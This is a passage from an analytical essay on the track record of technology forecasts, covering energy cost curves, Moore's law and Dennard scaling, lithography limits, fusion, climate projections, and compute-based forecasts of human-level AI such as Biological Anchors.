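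Solar power was also an unusually favourable case for cost curves. Way and colleagues say that energy-economy models do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels, and that the costs of most technologies stay roughly flat. For coal, oil and gas, they use a formula in which prices drift back towards an average, rather than Wright's law. Anyone applying a cost curve must first judge that the technology is one of the minority whose costs fall, and hindsight makes that judgement look easier than it was.

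*Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar power and batteries were still too pessimistic. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) looked for the cause in about 570 scenarios from 13 energy-economy models. For each scenario, they forecast the cost of solar assuming the same solar capacity in 2040, so that differences in deployment would not affect the comparison. The scenario's solar cost was higher than their median forecast in 85 percent of cases.

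Most of this gap came from old data. Many scenarios started from a solar cost that was too high, and once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting point, most of them agreed well with the curve. Several scenarios also projected less solar capacity for 2040 than the world already had in 2026. But nobody knows yet what solar power will cost in 2040, so this study shows only how far the forecasts disagree. Farmer also co-wrote the hindcasts of cost curves described earlier and the study by Way and colleagues, so much of the evidence for curves in energy comes from one research group.

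### Estimates built up from components

An *engineering estimate* looks more like a physical theory. An analyst splits a technology into parts, adds up the costs of materials, equipment, processing and finance, and calculates how a specific change would affect the total. For example, a more efficient solar cell needs less glass and land to produce the same amount of power. But as Gambhir and colleagues explain, adding up the costs doesn't show how the cost of each part will change. The analyst has to get that from experts or cost curves, and any errors in those sources carry over into the estimate. An estimate based on the parts of today's design can also miss a radically different design.

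Gambhir and colleagues checked engineering estimates, expert elicitations and learning curves (Wright's law) against the actual costs of offshore wind and nuclear power. Offshore wind costs fell faster after 2014 than any method had forecast, and nuclear costs rose faster than any had forecast. The comparison can't show which method was best, because some forecasts were for Britain or the United States while the actual costs were global averages. But it does show that the engineering estimates, despite their detailed breakdowns, had the same errors as the other methods.

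Forecasters deliberately left out some of the causes that mattered. The engineering study of offshore wind explicitly excluded planning, supply chains and finance. The researchers who asked experts about nuclear power told them to assume "favorable" regulation. Gambhir and colleagues argue that forecasters would do better if they considered the whole system around a technology, including markets, suppliers and public acceptance. That sounds reasonable, but they chose these factors after seeing the actual costs. A forecaster in 2012 with the same list would still have had to guess that auctions would help wind power and that nuclear projects would overrun.

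Some evidence suggests that such a list improves a forecaster's sense of uncertainty. Gambhir and colleagues cite an experiment in which 133 people answered questions about electric and self-driving vehicles. Participants who had to consider policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges for future values, and were less overconfident about present-day ones, than those who didn't. This doesn't show that their central forecasts were better.

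A breakdown into parts is most useful when the parts follow different trends. Baumgärtner and Farmer use this formula for the cost of a unit of electricity from solar or wind power:

L = (I · C + O) / Y

Here I is the investment per unit of capacity, C is the share of I that investors must recover each year, O is the yearly operating cost, and Y is the electricity a unit of capacity produces in a year. They further divide I into the cost of the main piece of equipment and the cost of everything else, such as installation and permits.

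For solar power, the division makes little difference. Since 1990, module costs and other investment costs have both fallen by about 12 percent a year, and a simple learning curve performs about as well as the detailed model. For wind power, turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year, but other investment costs have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that larger turbines are harder to install, which cancels out the savings from installers' experience.

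Suppose a wind project costs $100, of which $60 is for the turbine. If only the turbine gets cheaper, by 4 percent a year, the total falls by 2.4 percent in the first year. Extending that rate for thirty years gives $48. But by then the turbine will cost about $18 and the rest will still cost $40, so the total will be $58. This error grows with the length of the forecast, because the total can never fall below $40. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, with a real floor of about $35.

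This partly revives the assumption of floor costs, which failed badly for solar power and for which Way and colleagues had found no empirical evidence. The new floor is based on decades of flat installation costs, whereas the old ones were largely guesswork. Baumgärtner and Farmer tested their model by leaving out the most recent data, and its forecasts matched those data within the expected error. That is encouraging, but the detailed model and a simple curve differ most in the decades still to come. The method is also still partly extrapolation, because it projects each component from its own past.

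Another approach uses engineering knowledge to estimate how fast a technology will improve, without asking anyone to predict its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2026) asked experts how complex each component was and how much it needed to be customised for each site, then used the improvement rates of past technologies with similar traits. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83 and 100 percent of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. Three technologies are a small sample, and the researchers ran this check after the costs were known. But the approach could be valuable for new technologies, which have no cost record to extrapolate.

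### Adding twenty indicators to a technology's own history

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, ran a larger test outside energy. They assembled about 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 204 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they measured the level that roughly the best one percent of products reached each year. The task was to forecast whether this frontier would jump by more than about 26 percent in a given year.

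M'Hamdi and Jeong fitted two models for each test year from 2005 to 2023, using only data from earlier years. The simpler model used only the frontier's own history: its recent changes, its current level and the time since its last jump. The larger model added twenty indicators, including competition between manufacturers, growth in the number of products, and progress in related capabilities.

The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. The main measure was the chance that a model gave a higher probability to a case where a jump occurred than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The larger model scored 0.042 lower on average and did worse in 15 of the 19 years. It was also overconfident. When it gave a jump a 30 to 40 percent chance, one followed only 10 percent of the time.

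The simpler model also predicted poorly. Jumps occurred in 262 of 2,393 cases, or 11 percent. A forecaster who gave every case an 11 percent probability would have had an average squared error of 0.0975, compared with 0.0980 for the simpler model and 0.1048 for the larger one. Nobody could have known the exact rate in advance, but the comparison suggests that a capability's history was of very little help in predicting when it would jump. The study is therefore better evidence against adding indicators than for extrapolating trends.

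It is also weak evidence against causal theories of technology. The catalogues don't include sales figures, prices or what it costs a customer to switch to a new component, and M'Hamdi and Jeong stress that demand may act through exactly these factors. No theory fixed the size of each indicator's effect, so all the effects had to be estimated from the data. In the earliest test years there were as few as 55 past cases, and at the average rate only about six of those would have been jumps. With so little data, a model can easily fit coincidences. Way and colleagues had the same worry about cost models that include patents and research spending, and left those factors out of their own forecasts.

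### Why knowing a real cause may not improve a forecast

A factor can cause progress and still be of little use in forecasting it. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of technological change during the Second World War which indicates that stimulating demand lowers prices, as Wright's law implies. But Wright's law and a plain exponential trend predicted about equally well.

The reason becomes clear if the forecast error is split into parts. Suppose an outcome Y depends on a driver X, so that Y = bX + u, where b is the strength of the effect and u is everything the model leaves out. A forecaster has to estimate b and predict X. If b′ and X′ are those two guesses, the error is

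Y − b′X′ = u + (b − b′) · X′ + b · (X − X′)

The term u is *structural error*, which comes from missing causes or the wrong form of equation. The next term is *parameter error*, which comes from a wrong estimate of the effect, and the last is *driver error*, which comes from a wrong prediction of the cause. A trend forecast doesn't need b or X, but its structural error is larger because it leaves out changes in how the driver behaves. A causal model is more accurate only if it removes more structural error than the other two terms add. The errors can also cancel by luck, so a single good forecast doesn't prove the model was right.

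Suppose a product costs $100 and follows Wright's law, with its cost falling by 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows steadily at a rate of 0.30 a year, as in the earlier example, the product will cost $38 after ten years. The table shows what a forecaster would predict after underestimating the learning rate, production growth, or both.

| Forecaster's learning rate | True production growth | Half the true growth |
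|---|---|---|
| 20% per doubling (correct) | $38 | $62 |
| 15% per doubling | $49 | $70 |

If production keeps growing steadily, extrapolating the cost trend also gives $38. If growth halves, the cost will be $62, and Wright's law gives the better forecast only if the forecaster predicted the slowdown.

Real estimates of the learning rate vary much more than in this table. Gambhir and colleagues list 13 studies of solar power with rates from 10 to 47 percent per doubling. Over five doublings, costs fall by 41 percent at the lowest rate and 96 percent at the highest. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that models with different but equally defensible structures can give very different forecasts even from the same learning rate. The models differ, for instance, in whether experience gained in one region lowers costs in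 another.

How researchers score a causal model determines which of these errors they see. If they give the model the actual later values of its drivers, as Way and colleagues did with deployment, driver error disappears. This is a good test of whether the model describes the causes correctly, and researchers also use it for climate projections. The air travel study was a stricter test because its errors included driver error.

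Causal models therefore have the most to offer when the driver is easier to predict than the outcome, or when the person using the forecast controls it. A government deciding whether to order a million solar modules doesn't have to predict its own order. A driver may also have a visible limit. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth has to slow before then. Extending the cost trend gives about $8 per megawatt-hour for solar power in 2050, while Wright's law with plausible slower growth gives $12 to $15. They still consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts.

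## When has physical theory predicted technology well, and when badly?

The causal models of air travel and energy costs had to estimate the strength of each effect from past data. With physics, a forecaster can often calculate that strength from a laboratory-tested equation, which leaves less room for error. But physics doesn't predict how much money people will spend, and a forecaster can apply a correct law to the wrong design. Chips illustrate both problems well because engineers published trends and physical limits for the same devices.

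### How Moore predicted a break in his own trend

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), ten years after his first forecast, Moore reported that the number of components on the most complex chips had kept doubling about once a year. He split the rise since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into three causes. Chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines fitted about 32 times as many components into a given area. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less space.

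Moore saw no reason for the first two causes to slow down soon. But Intel's newest memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), had almost no wasted space left, so he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. He predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the 1970s.

By Moore's figures, larger chips account for 4.3 of the 16 doublings in 16 years, finer lines for 5 and cleverness for 6.6. Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain, or one every 1.7 years. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) explains that he rounded the share of cleverness up to half for simplicity, which gave him a doubling every two years.

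Moore was right about the new rate, but the slowdown began at once, not after the five years he had expected. He writes that he expected the delay because he knew Intel was developing larger CCD memories, which he thought would keep the yearly doubling going. However, radiation from the chips' own packaging erased stored data, and Intel dropped the technology after one product.

Even so, the forecast was much better than a plain extrapolation. Ten more years of yearly doubling would have taken 65,000 components to 67 million by 1985. Doubling every two years from 1975, which Moore later said would have been much more accurate, gives 2 million, and he predicted "several million" in his speech. He improved on the trend by finding the one part of it that was about to run out, and he extrapolated the other two parts.

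Extrapolating the parts can also go wrong. Moore said in the same speech that silicon wafers had grown about as fast as chips and would continue to grow. A colleague later worked out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000, but in 2006 the industry was using 12-inch wafers.

Splitting a forecast into parts can also show that several forecasts can't all be true. Moore recalls a 1964 panel at which one executive predicted that the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, another predicted 250,000 gates per wafer, and a third predicted a cost of $10 per wafer. Together these implied that the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year, costing $30,000. Moore had thought the forecast of 750 million gates perceptive, but it proved far too low. The forecast of 250,000 gates per wafer, which he had thought ridiculous, came true.

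Moore's law has also been accurate partly because people believed in it. Moore says that once companies noticed a new generation of chips arrived every three years, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of each other.

### Dennard's rules and the voltage that would not shrink

In 1965 Moore noted that a smaller circuit can run faster for the same power per unit of area. Dennard's rules later explained how much faster. According to *MOSFET Scaling*, an account from inside IBM, the idea was to keep the electric fields in a transistor constant as it shrank, so that small transistors would be as reliable as large ones. Dennard and Gaensslen worked out the theory and its limitations within a few days.

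They tested the rules only at κ = 5, by shrinking a transistor's channel from 5 micrometres to 1. The Computer History Museum's *1974* reports that the industry had reached dimensions below 0.1 micrometres by 2006, a κ of about 50. Manufacturers didn't follow the rules strictly, but the theory was still a useful guide at ten times the scaling they had tested.

Dennard scaling failed because of a problem that Dennard and colleagues had described in 1974. A switched-off transistor still leaks a little current, and the leakage rises exponentially as engineers lower the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by about a tenth of a volt makes the leakage roughly ten times worse. This relationship depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking the transistor does not help. The group considered reducing the temperature by the same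 factor as the transistor's dimensions, but a fivefold reduction would have meant running chips at about 60 kelvin, and cooling them would have disrupted the rest of the theory. They concluded that engineers would have to accept the leakage.

If the threshold can't fall, the supply voltage can't fall much either. The power that a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

C · V² · f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the switching frequency. Under Dennard's rules, the changes in C and f cancel out, so the whole saving in power comes from lowering V. If V stays fixed, each transistor uses as much power as before. But κ² times as many transistors now fit into the same area, so the chip produces κ² times as much heat. With a κ of 1.4, a typical step between generations, the heat doubles each time.

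The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when processor clock speeds stopped rising. By then engineers were struggling to get voltages below one volt, and the transistor's insulating layer leaked badly when less than seven atoms thick.

Luu argued that engineers saw this coming, but he gave no dated forecast. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* gives one. In 1995 Davari, Dennard and Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained the leakage in detail and judged that it would remain manageable for that period, which was about right. But their guidelines ended in 2004, so they did not predict that scaling would fail soon afterwards.

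The industry's official roadmap did worse. The 2005 edition assumed that clock speeds would grow by 17 percent a year through 2022, a more than tenfold rise from 2007. The 2007 edition cut this to 8 percent, and only then listed total power among the reasons for slower growth. The roadmap's figures were partly targets to encourage progress, so they may not show what engineers expected. Asked about this, Dennard replied that he could not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", and that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." The engineers knew which condition would fail, but not whether someone would find a way around it in time, as had happened with earlier problems.

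### The smallest workable transistor

In the 1960s Moore asked Carver Mead, a physicist at Caltech, whether *tunnelling* would limit how small transistors could get. Tunnelling is a quantum effect that lets electrons leak through very thin insulation. Mead and his student Bruce Hoeneisen calculated that transistors would still work at 150 nanometres if engineers only shrank them and lowered the voltages. Mead presented the work in 1968, and the full paper followed in 1972.

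Mead told Courtland in *Q&A* that 150 nanometres was about a hundred times smaller than anybody had thought possible. He may remember the surprise as greater than it was, because 150 nanometres was also about a hundred times smaller than the features factories were then printing. Some researchers had been considering much smaller sizes. According to Pease, researchers had used electron beams to draw lines under 100 nanometres wide by 1960, although drawing a thin line is much easier than making a working transistor.

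Hoeneisen and Mead correctly predicted that such small transistors would work, decades before anyone could mass-produce them. But transistors kept shrinking past the lower limit they calculated, because they had assumed the materials would stay the same and engineers changed them.

One accurate forecast concerned the insulating layer between a transistor's gate, which switches the current on and off, and the silicon below. *The Relentless March of the MOSFET Gate Oxide Thickness to Zero* (2000), from Bell Labs, warned that current tunnelling through the layer might rule out the usual material, silicon dioxide, below 1.3 nanometres. By 2006, when commercial layers were down to 1.2 nanometres, Moore described the leakage as a problem.

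But the insulation was made thin only to increase the gate's capacitance. The gate works as a capacitor, and its capacitance per unit of area is proportional to k/t, where t is the thickness of the insulation and k is a property of the material. A material with a higher k can therefore be thicker and provide the same capacitance. Moore describes an experimental layer 3.0 nanometres thick with 1.6 times the capacitance of a 1.2-nanometre layer of silicon dioxide and less than a hundredth of the leakage. Its k must have been about four times that of silicon dioxide (1.6 × 3.0/1.2).

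Intel began selling chips with such a material in 2007. The 2001 edition of the roadmap had forecast that such materials might be necessary by around 2005, about two years too early. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* concludes that engineers could easily foresee the problem, but not which solution would work. Finding one that did took about a decade of experiments.

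Taur (2002) stated a limit more carefully, making clear which conditions it depended on. He judged that a channel length of 25 nanometres was probably close to the limit for conventional transistors, then considered how low temperatures might allow 10 nanometres. Manufacturers later moved to fin-shaped transistors, which his estimate did not cover.

### The limits announced for optical lithography

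Factories print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. This is *optical lithography*, and the smallest feature it can print is

R = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture, which measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the coating and the rest of the process. *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) describes how experts had been using this equation since 1977 to predict that optical lithography would soon reach its limits.

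The experts of 1977 took k₁ to be about 1.0 and the largest practical aperture to be 0.167. They thought wavelengths below about 240 nanometres would be too difficult to use. These figures give a limit of about 1.44 micrometres. X-rays and electron beams have far shorter wavelengths, so the experts expected one or the other to take over before 1990.

The limit on the aperture also appeared to come from physics. A larger lens prints finer features, but it has a smaller *depth of focus*, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp:

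D = k₂ · λ / NA²

with k₂ = 0.5. To leave a margin of error, chipmakers wanted D to be three times R. If D = 3R, the wavelength cancels out, leaving NA = k₂/(3k₁), or about 0.167. A different light source would not change this.

Both equations are sound, but the factor of 3 was based on how factories worked in 1977, and the value of k₁ on the coatings they had. Chipmakers learned to manage with D equal to R, which allows an aperture of 0.5. Existing machines used mirrors, which are hard to build with apertures above 0.167, but Nikon and Canon made glass lenses with much larger apertures. Better coatings and process control reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in laboratories. With k₁ and NA both at 0.5, the limit is 0.24 micrometres, a sixth of the original figure, at the same wavelength.

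Henderson argues that years of small improvements to one design had led engineers to mistake current performance for an absolute limit. As a result, IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, but Pease notes that neither X-rays nor electron beams replaced light, despite their finer resolution.

Experts repeatedly predicted the end of optical lithography too early. When Henderson wrote, they put its limit at about 0.20 micrometres and expected a replacement within three or four years at the current rate of progress. Resor recalls a later roadmap, also soon abandoned by the industry, on which optical lithography would end before reaching 0.10 micrometres. SemiWiki reports that it went on to produce the "14 nanometre" generation of chips, though by then such names no longer matched the size of any printed feature. In 2006 Moore said the industry would need extreme ultraviolet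 light, at a wavelength of 13 nanometres, "before too long", but it reached mass production only around 2019.

Extending the trend in line widths would have given a better forecast than these limits. By Moore's 1975 figures, finer lines had doubled the density of components about every 3.2 years. Starting from 5 micrometres in 1975, that rate gives lines of about 0.64 micrometres in 1994. Henderson reports that machines were by then printing lines "considerably less than a micron" wide, well below the supposed limit of 1.44 micrometres. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts of 1977, because most of them did not think that lines would stop shrinking, but were wrong about which tool would print them. Henderson chose this case because the predictions had failed, so it doesn't show how often such limits prove wrong.

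### Rockets, satellites and molecular machines

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a theory of space travel in 1903. His rocket equation is

Δv = v · ln(m₀/m₁)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ its mass once it has burned its fuel. Reaching a low orbit takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. A gunpowder rocket with an exhaust speed of 1 kilometre per second would have to weigh 12,000 times as much at launch as at the end. Liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which Tsiolkovsky proposed, give an exhaust speed of about 4.4, and the ratio falls to 8.5. The equation thus showed that spaceflight was possible and which fuels to try. But it contains no dates, and the first satellite flew 54 years later, on a rocket that the Soviet Union had developed as a missile.

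In October 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed in the magazine *Wireless World* that three satellites about 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth could relay radio signals to the whole planet. Newton's laws imply that a satellite at that distance orbits once a day, so it stays above the same point on the equator. Communications satellites still use this orbit. In a letter to the magazine earlier that year, Clarke had guessed that such satellites were "perhaps half a century ahead", which would mean 1995. The first one to stay over a fixed point reached orbit in 1964, so he was about 31 years too pessimistic. He had also imagined space stations with crews, partly because radio equipment in 1945 needed people to replace its valves.

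Eric Drexler, an American engineer, turned this kind of reasoning into a method in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). He argued that an engineer can check a design against known physical law long before anyone has the tools to build it. If the design works on paper with generous margins for error, it sets a lower bound on what future technology could do. New discoveries might allow something better, but they wouldn't make the design stop working. The method doesn't predict what people will build or when.

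Drexler applied physical theory to machines that would assemble products molecule by molecule. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that the machines' "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler replied that his designs did not use such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already build things from molecules. In 2006 a National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might become. Forty years after Drexler's first book, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler.

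That doesn't refute him, because he claimed only that it was possible and set no date. But his argument depends on the calculations covering every important effect. Newton's laws cover nearly all of them for a satellite, whereas a designer could easily overlook one in a machine with billions of moving molecular parts.

### Fusion power

The basic requirement for fusion power has been clear since 1955, when the British engineer John Lawson worked out how hot, dense and well insulated the fuel must be. In a common modern form, a plasma of deuterium and tritium heats itself enough to keep burning if

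n · T · τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Here n is the density of the plasma, T its temperature and τ the *confinement time*, a measure of how slowly the plasma loses heat. The best temperature is over 100 million degrees.

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted at a United Nations conference that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. No experiment produced more fusion energy than it delivered to its target until December 2022, 47 years after his deadline, when the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released, and no fusion plant supplies electricity yet.

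Lawson's condition is still correct. It gives the energy confinement time, τ, that a reactor needs, but not how large a machine must be to achieve it. That depends on turbulence in the plasma, which theorists could not calculate well enough, so designers of magnetic fusion machines fitted curves to the results of existing ones. Forecasts of when fusion would work therefore used physics for the target, extrapolation for the size of the machine, and a guess about who would pay for it.

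In 1976 the US government's energy research agency estimated when a demonstration fusion reactor could run under different budgets. The dates ranged from 1990 with maximum effort to 2005 with moderate funding. The agency warned that if funding stayed where it was, a reactor might never be built. Spending later fell below even that level, so the lack of a reactor by 2005 neither refutes nor supports the estimates. The planners could only estimate how much sooner a doubled budget would produce a reactor, because physics had not determined it.

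### Climate projections

Climate models are the best-scored long-range forecasts that rest on physics, though they don't forecast technology. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched for every early paper that projected both future temperatures and the gases that would cause them, then added the main projections from the IPCC's reports. They compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001, with what happened up to 2017 or until the projection ended. They left an eighteenth, from 2007, out of the main results because ten years was too short to judge it.

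Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection twice to separate faulty physics from driver error, meaning wrong assumptions about emissions. They first compared the projected rate of warming with the actual rate. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 percent interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

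They then compared the amount of warming per unit of *forcing*, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system. The measure is

3.7 · ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing caused by people, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent.

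James Hansen's 1988 climate projections featured in testimony to the United States Congress. The scenario he called most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54 percent, but much of the error came from his assumptions about methane and industrial gases, not from his physics. The scenario assumed that forcing would grow 27 percent faster than it did. Adjusting for this, by dividing 1.54 by 1.27, leaves an overestimate of about 21 percent, which is within the uncertainty of the data.

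Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than predicting no change in temperature. The average score was 0.69 both with and without the correction. The correction raised the scores of the later models shown here and lowered those of the earlier ones.

| Projection | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
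|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen, 1981 (scenario 1) | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988 (scenario B) | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The models from 1970 ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. These errors largely cancelled out, so the models were partly right by luck, and a score based only on temperatures would have hidden this. The rise from 10 to 14 consistent projections also slightly overstates how well the models did, because past forcing is uncertain, and a wider range of uncertainty makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

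Hausfather and colleagues did not compare the climate projections with a trend line, but this hardly matters for those from the early 1970s. People then thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would have predicted little or no warming. Theory is most valuable to a forecaster when it predicts a change of direction before it is visible in the data, as physics did here.

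By 1988 the warming was visible, and "no change" had become a weak baseline. Extending the temperature trend since about 1970 would have predicted a little under 0.2 degrees of warming per decade, which is close to what followed and more accurate than Hansen's middle scenario. But extending the trend since 1900 would have predicted far too little warming. A forecaster in 1988 needed a reason to start from 1970, and the best one available was the physics of greenhouse gases.

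### Possibility, impossibility and dates

Physical theory seems to help most in predicting what is possible and how an outcome responds to its causes, and least in predicting dates that depend on money and effort. Most of these cases fit this pattern. Clarke predicted the right orbit but got the decade wrong. Dennard's ratios and the climate models described responses correctly, but they relied on separate predictions of how transistors would shrink and how emissions would grow.

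The lithography limits fit this pattern less well, since they were claims about possibility and they were wrong. One working design is enough to prove something possible, but proving it impossible means ruling out every design, including those that use lenses and coatings nobody has invented. A few limits, such as the conservation of energy, do apply to all designs, but current technology is usually far from reaching them. Forecasters add assumptions about materials and factories to get a limit close enough to matter for planning, and those assumptions are what fail. Engineers can't change the climate's response to carbon dioxide the way they changed the insulation in a transistor, which may be one reason climate models' predictions have held up better.

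Combining a physical threshold with a steady trend towards it can sometimes predict a date, too. Shrinking lines from 5 micrometres in 1975 to Hoeneisen and Mead's 150 nanometres raises density about 1,100-fold, or ten doublings. At 3.2 years per doubling, that takes until about 2007, the year The Shape of Code gives for the end of Dennard scaling. The exact match is luck, since lines shrank faster than this once companies sped up, and the right threshold is easy to choose in hindsight. But even a ten-year error over three decades would be small compared with the errors in fusion forecasts.

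The difference is probably due to how the work was funded. Each new generation of chips earned money that paid for the next one, so effort and progress grew steadily. A fusion reactor earns nothing until it works, so progress depended on government funding, which rose and fell with oil prices and politics. Forecasters can often find out which of these situations a technology is in, though not from physics.

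None of this gives a hit rate for physical theory, because people remember the successes. Tsiolkovsky, famous for rockets, also spent decades promoting all-metal airships, which were physically possible but never caught on. Nuclear explosives for mining, one of the worst forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list, also broke no physical law. The climate study avoids this problem better than the others because Hausfather and colleagues set rules for which projections to include before scoring them. A similar study of technology would have to collect old feasibility arguments by a fixed rule, including those for machines that nobody built.

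## How have compute-based forecasts of human-level AI fared so far?

The best-known forecasts of human-level AI also combine a threshold with a steady trend. The forecaster estimates how much compute such an AI would need and how fast the available compute is growing, then works out when the two will meet. If the AI needs R operations, developers can now afford C, and C grows by a factor of g every year, the wait in years is

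t = log(R/C) / log(g)

The growth rate g comes from a trend. Forecasters have usually taken the requirement R from the theory that a machine would need about as much computation as the human brain. This theory is much weaker than transistor physics because it assumes that engineers and evolution get similar results from a given amount of computation. But the formula uses the logarithm of R, which reduces the effect of errors. If compute doubles every year, a requirement that is ten times too low makes the date only 3.3 years too early.

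### Moravec and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec published an early compute-based forecast of human-level AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) retells it in a partly invented dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second by scaling up from the computing done by the retina. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010 and human-level AI to arrive around the same time.

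The hardware forecast was good, since supercomputers had reached 10¹³ operations per second by 2008 at the latest. The AI forecast is already off by at least sixteen years. In the dialogue, an imaginary Moravec argues that even a thousandfold error in the brain estimate would delay AI by only ten years of Moore's law, to 2020. But by 2021, ten of Google's TPU v4 pods (clusters of AI chips) could together perform 10¹⁹ operations per second, a million times Moravec's figure.

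Moravec estimated the compute needed to run a brain but not the compute needed to train one. Including training would not have made his forecast accurate. A brain that performs 10¹³ operations per second does 10²² operations in 32 years, or about a billion seconds. OpenAI used about ten times as many to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was far from human-level. Either the brain does more computing than Moravec thought, or GPT-3 learned much less from each operation than a person does.

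Ray Kurzweil made a similar calculation in 2001. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. He expected $1,000 to buy ten billion times that much computing power by 2049, which implies growth of about 2.4-fold a year. Different graders have scored his predictions in general as anywhere from 7 to 86 percent accurate.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was far too optimistic. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the most influential compute-based forecast, reports in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that a dollar bought nearly 10¹⁸ operations in 2020, and that this amount was doubling about every two and a half years. A $1,000 computer that runs for three years, or about 10⁸ seconds, would therefore perform about 10¹³ operations per second if bought in 2020 and a little over 2 × 10¹³ if bought in 2023, roughly a thousandth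 of Kurzweil's figure. Even if this estimate is ten times too low, his forecast was about a hundred times too high.

Kurzweil's forecast for AI itself is not due until the late 2020s, as the AI Futures Project notes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). If he is right, it will be for reasons his calculation did not include, because companies now train AI in enormous data centres rather than on cheap personal computers. Moravec was right about the hardware and wrong about the AI, and Kurzweil may do the opposite, so in either case accuracy on one part is little evidence of accuracy on the other.

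### Biological Anchors

In 2020, while working at Open Philanthropy, Cotra released a draft report usually called Biological Anchors. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that its numbers were "very much in flux". The report estimates when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that, if many copies ran at once, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

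Cotra estimated the total compute that training would need with 2020 algorithms. She didn't know which feature of biology to compare this with, so she used six "anchors" and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises them.

| Anchor | Basis for the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized neural network, quick feedback | 10³² | 15% |
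| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized neural network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized neural network, very slow feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all of these are much too low.

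The three "horizon" anchors carry most of the weight. They follow from a formula of the form

R = F · H · D

Here F is the number of operations the model performs to process as much data as a person takes in in one second. Cotra set F at about the brain's level and assumed the model would have as many parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns) as existing neural networks with the same F. The number of parameters determines D, the number of examples the model needs. H is the *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. H is about one second for predicting the next word of a text, but it might be years for running a company. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds, and described H as the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

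The theory also depends on measurements of existing AI. Cotra assumed that D grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters, based on experiments with language models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that D should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which raises the D required for a model of a given size.

Cotra projected the growth of effective compute by extending three trends. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would rise faster until 2025 and then double every two years. She set a limit on each trend, such as capping spending at 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy.

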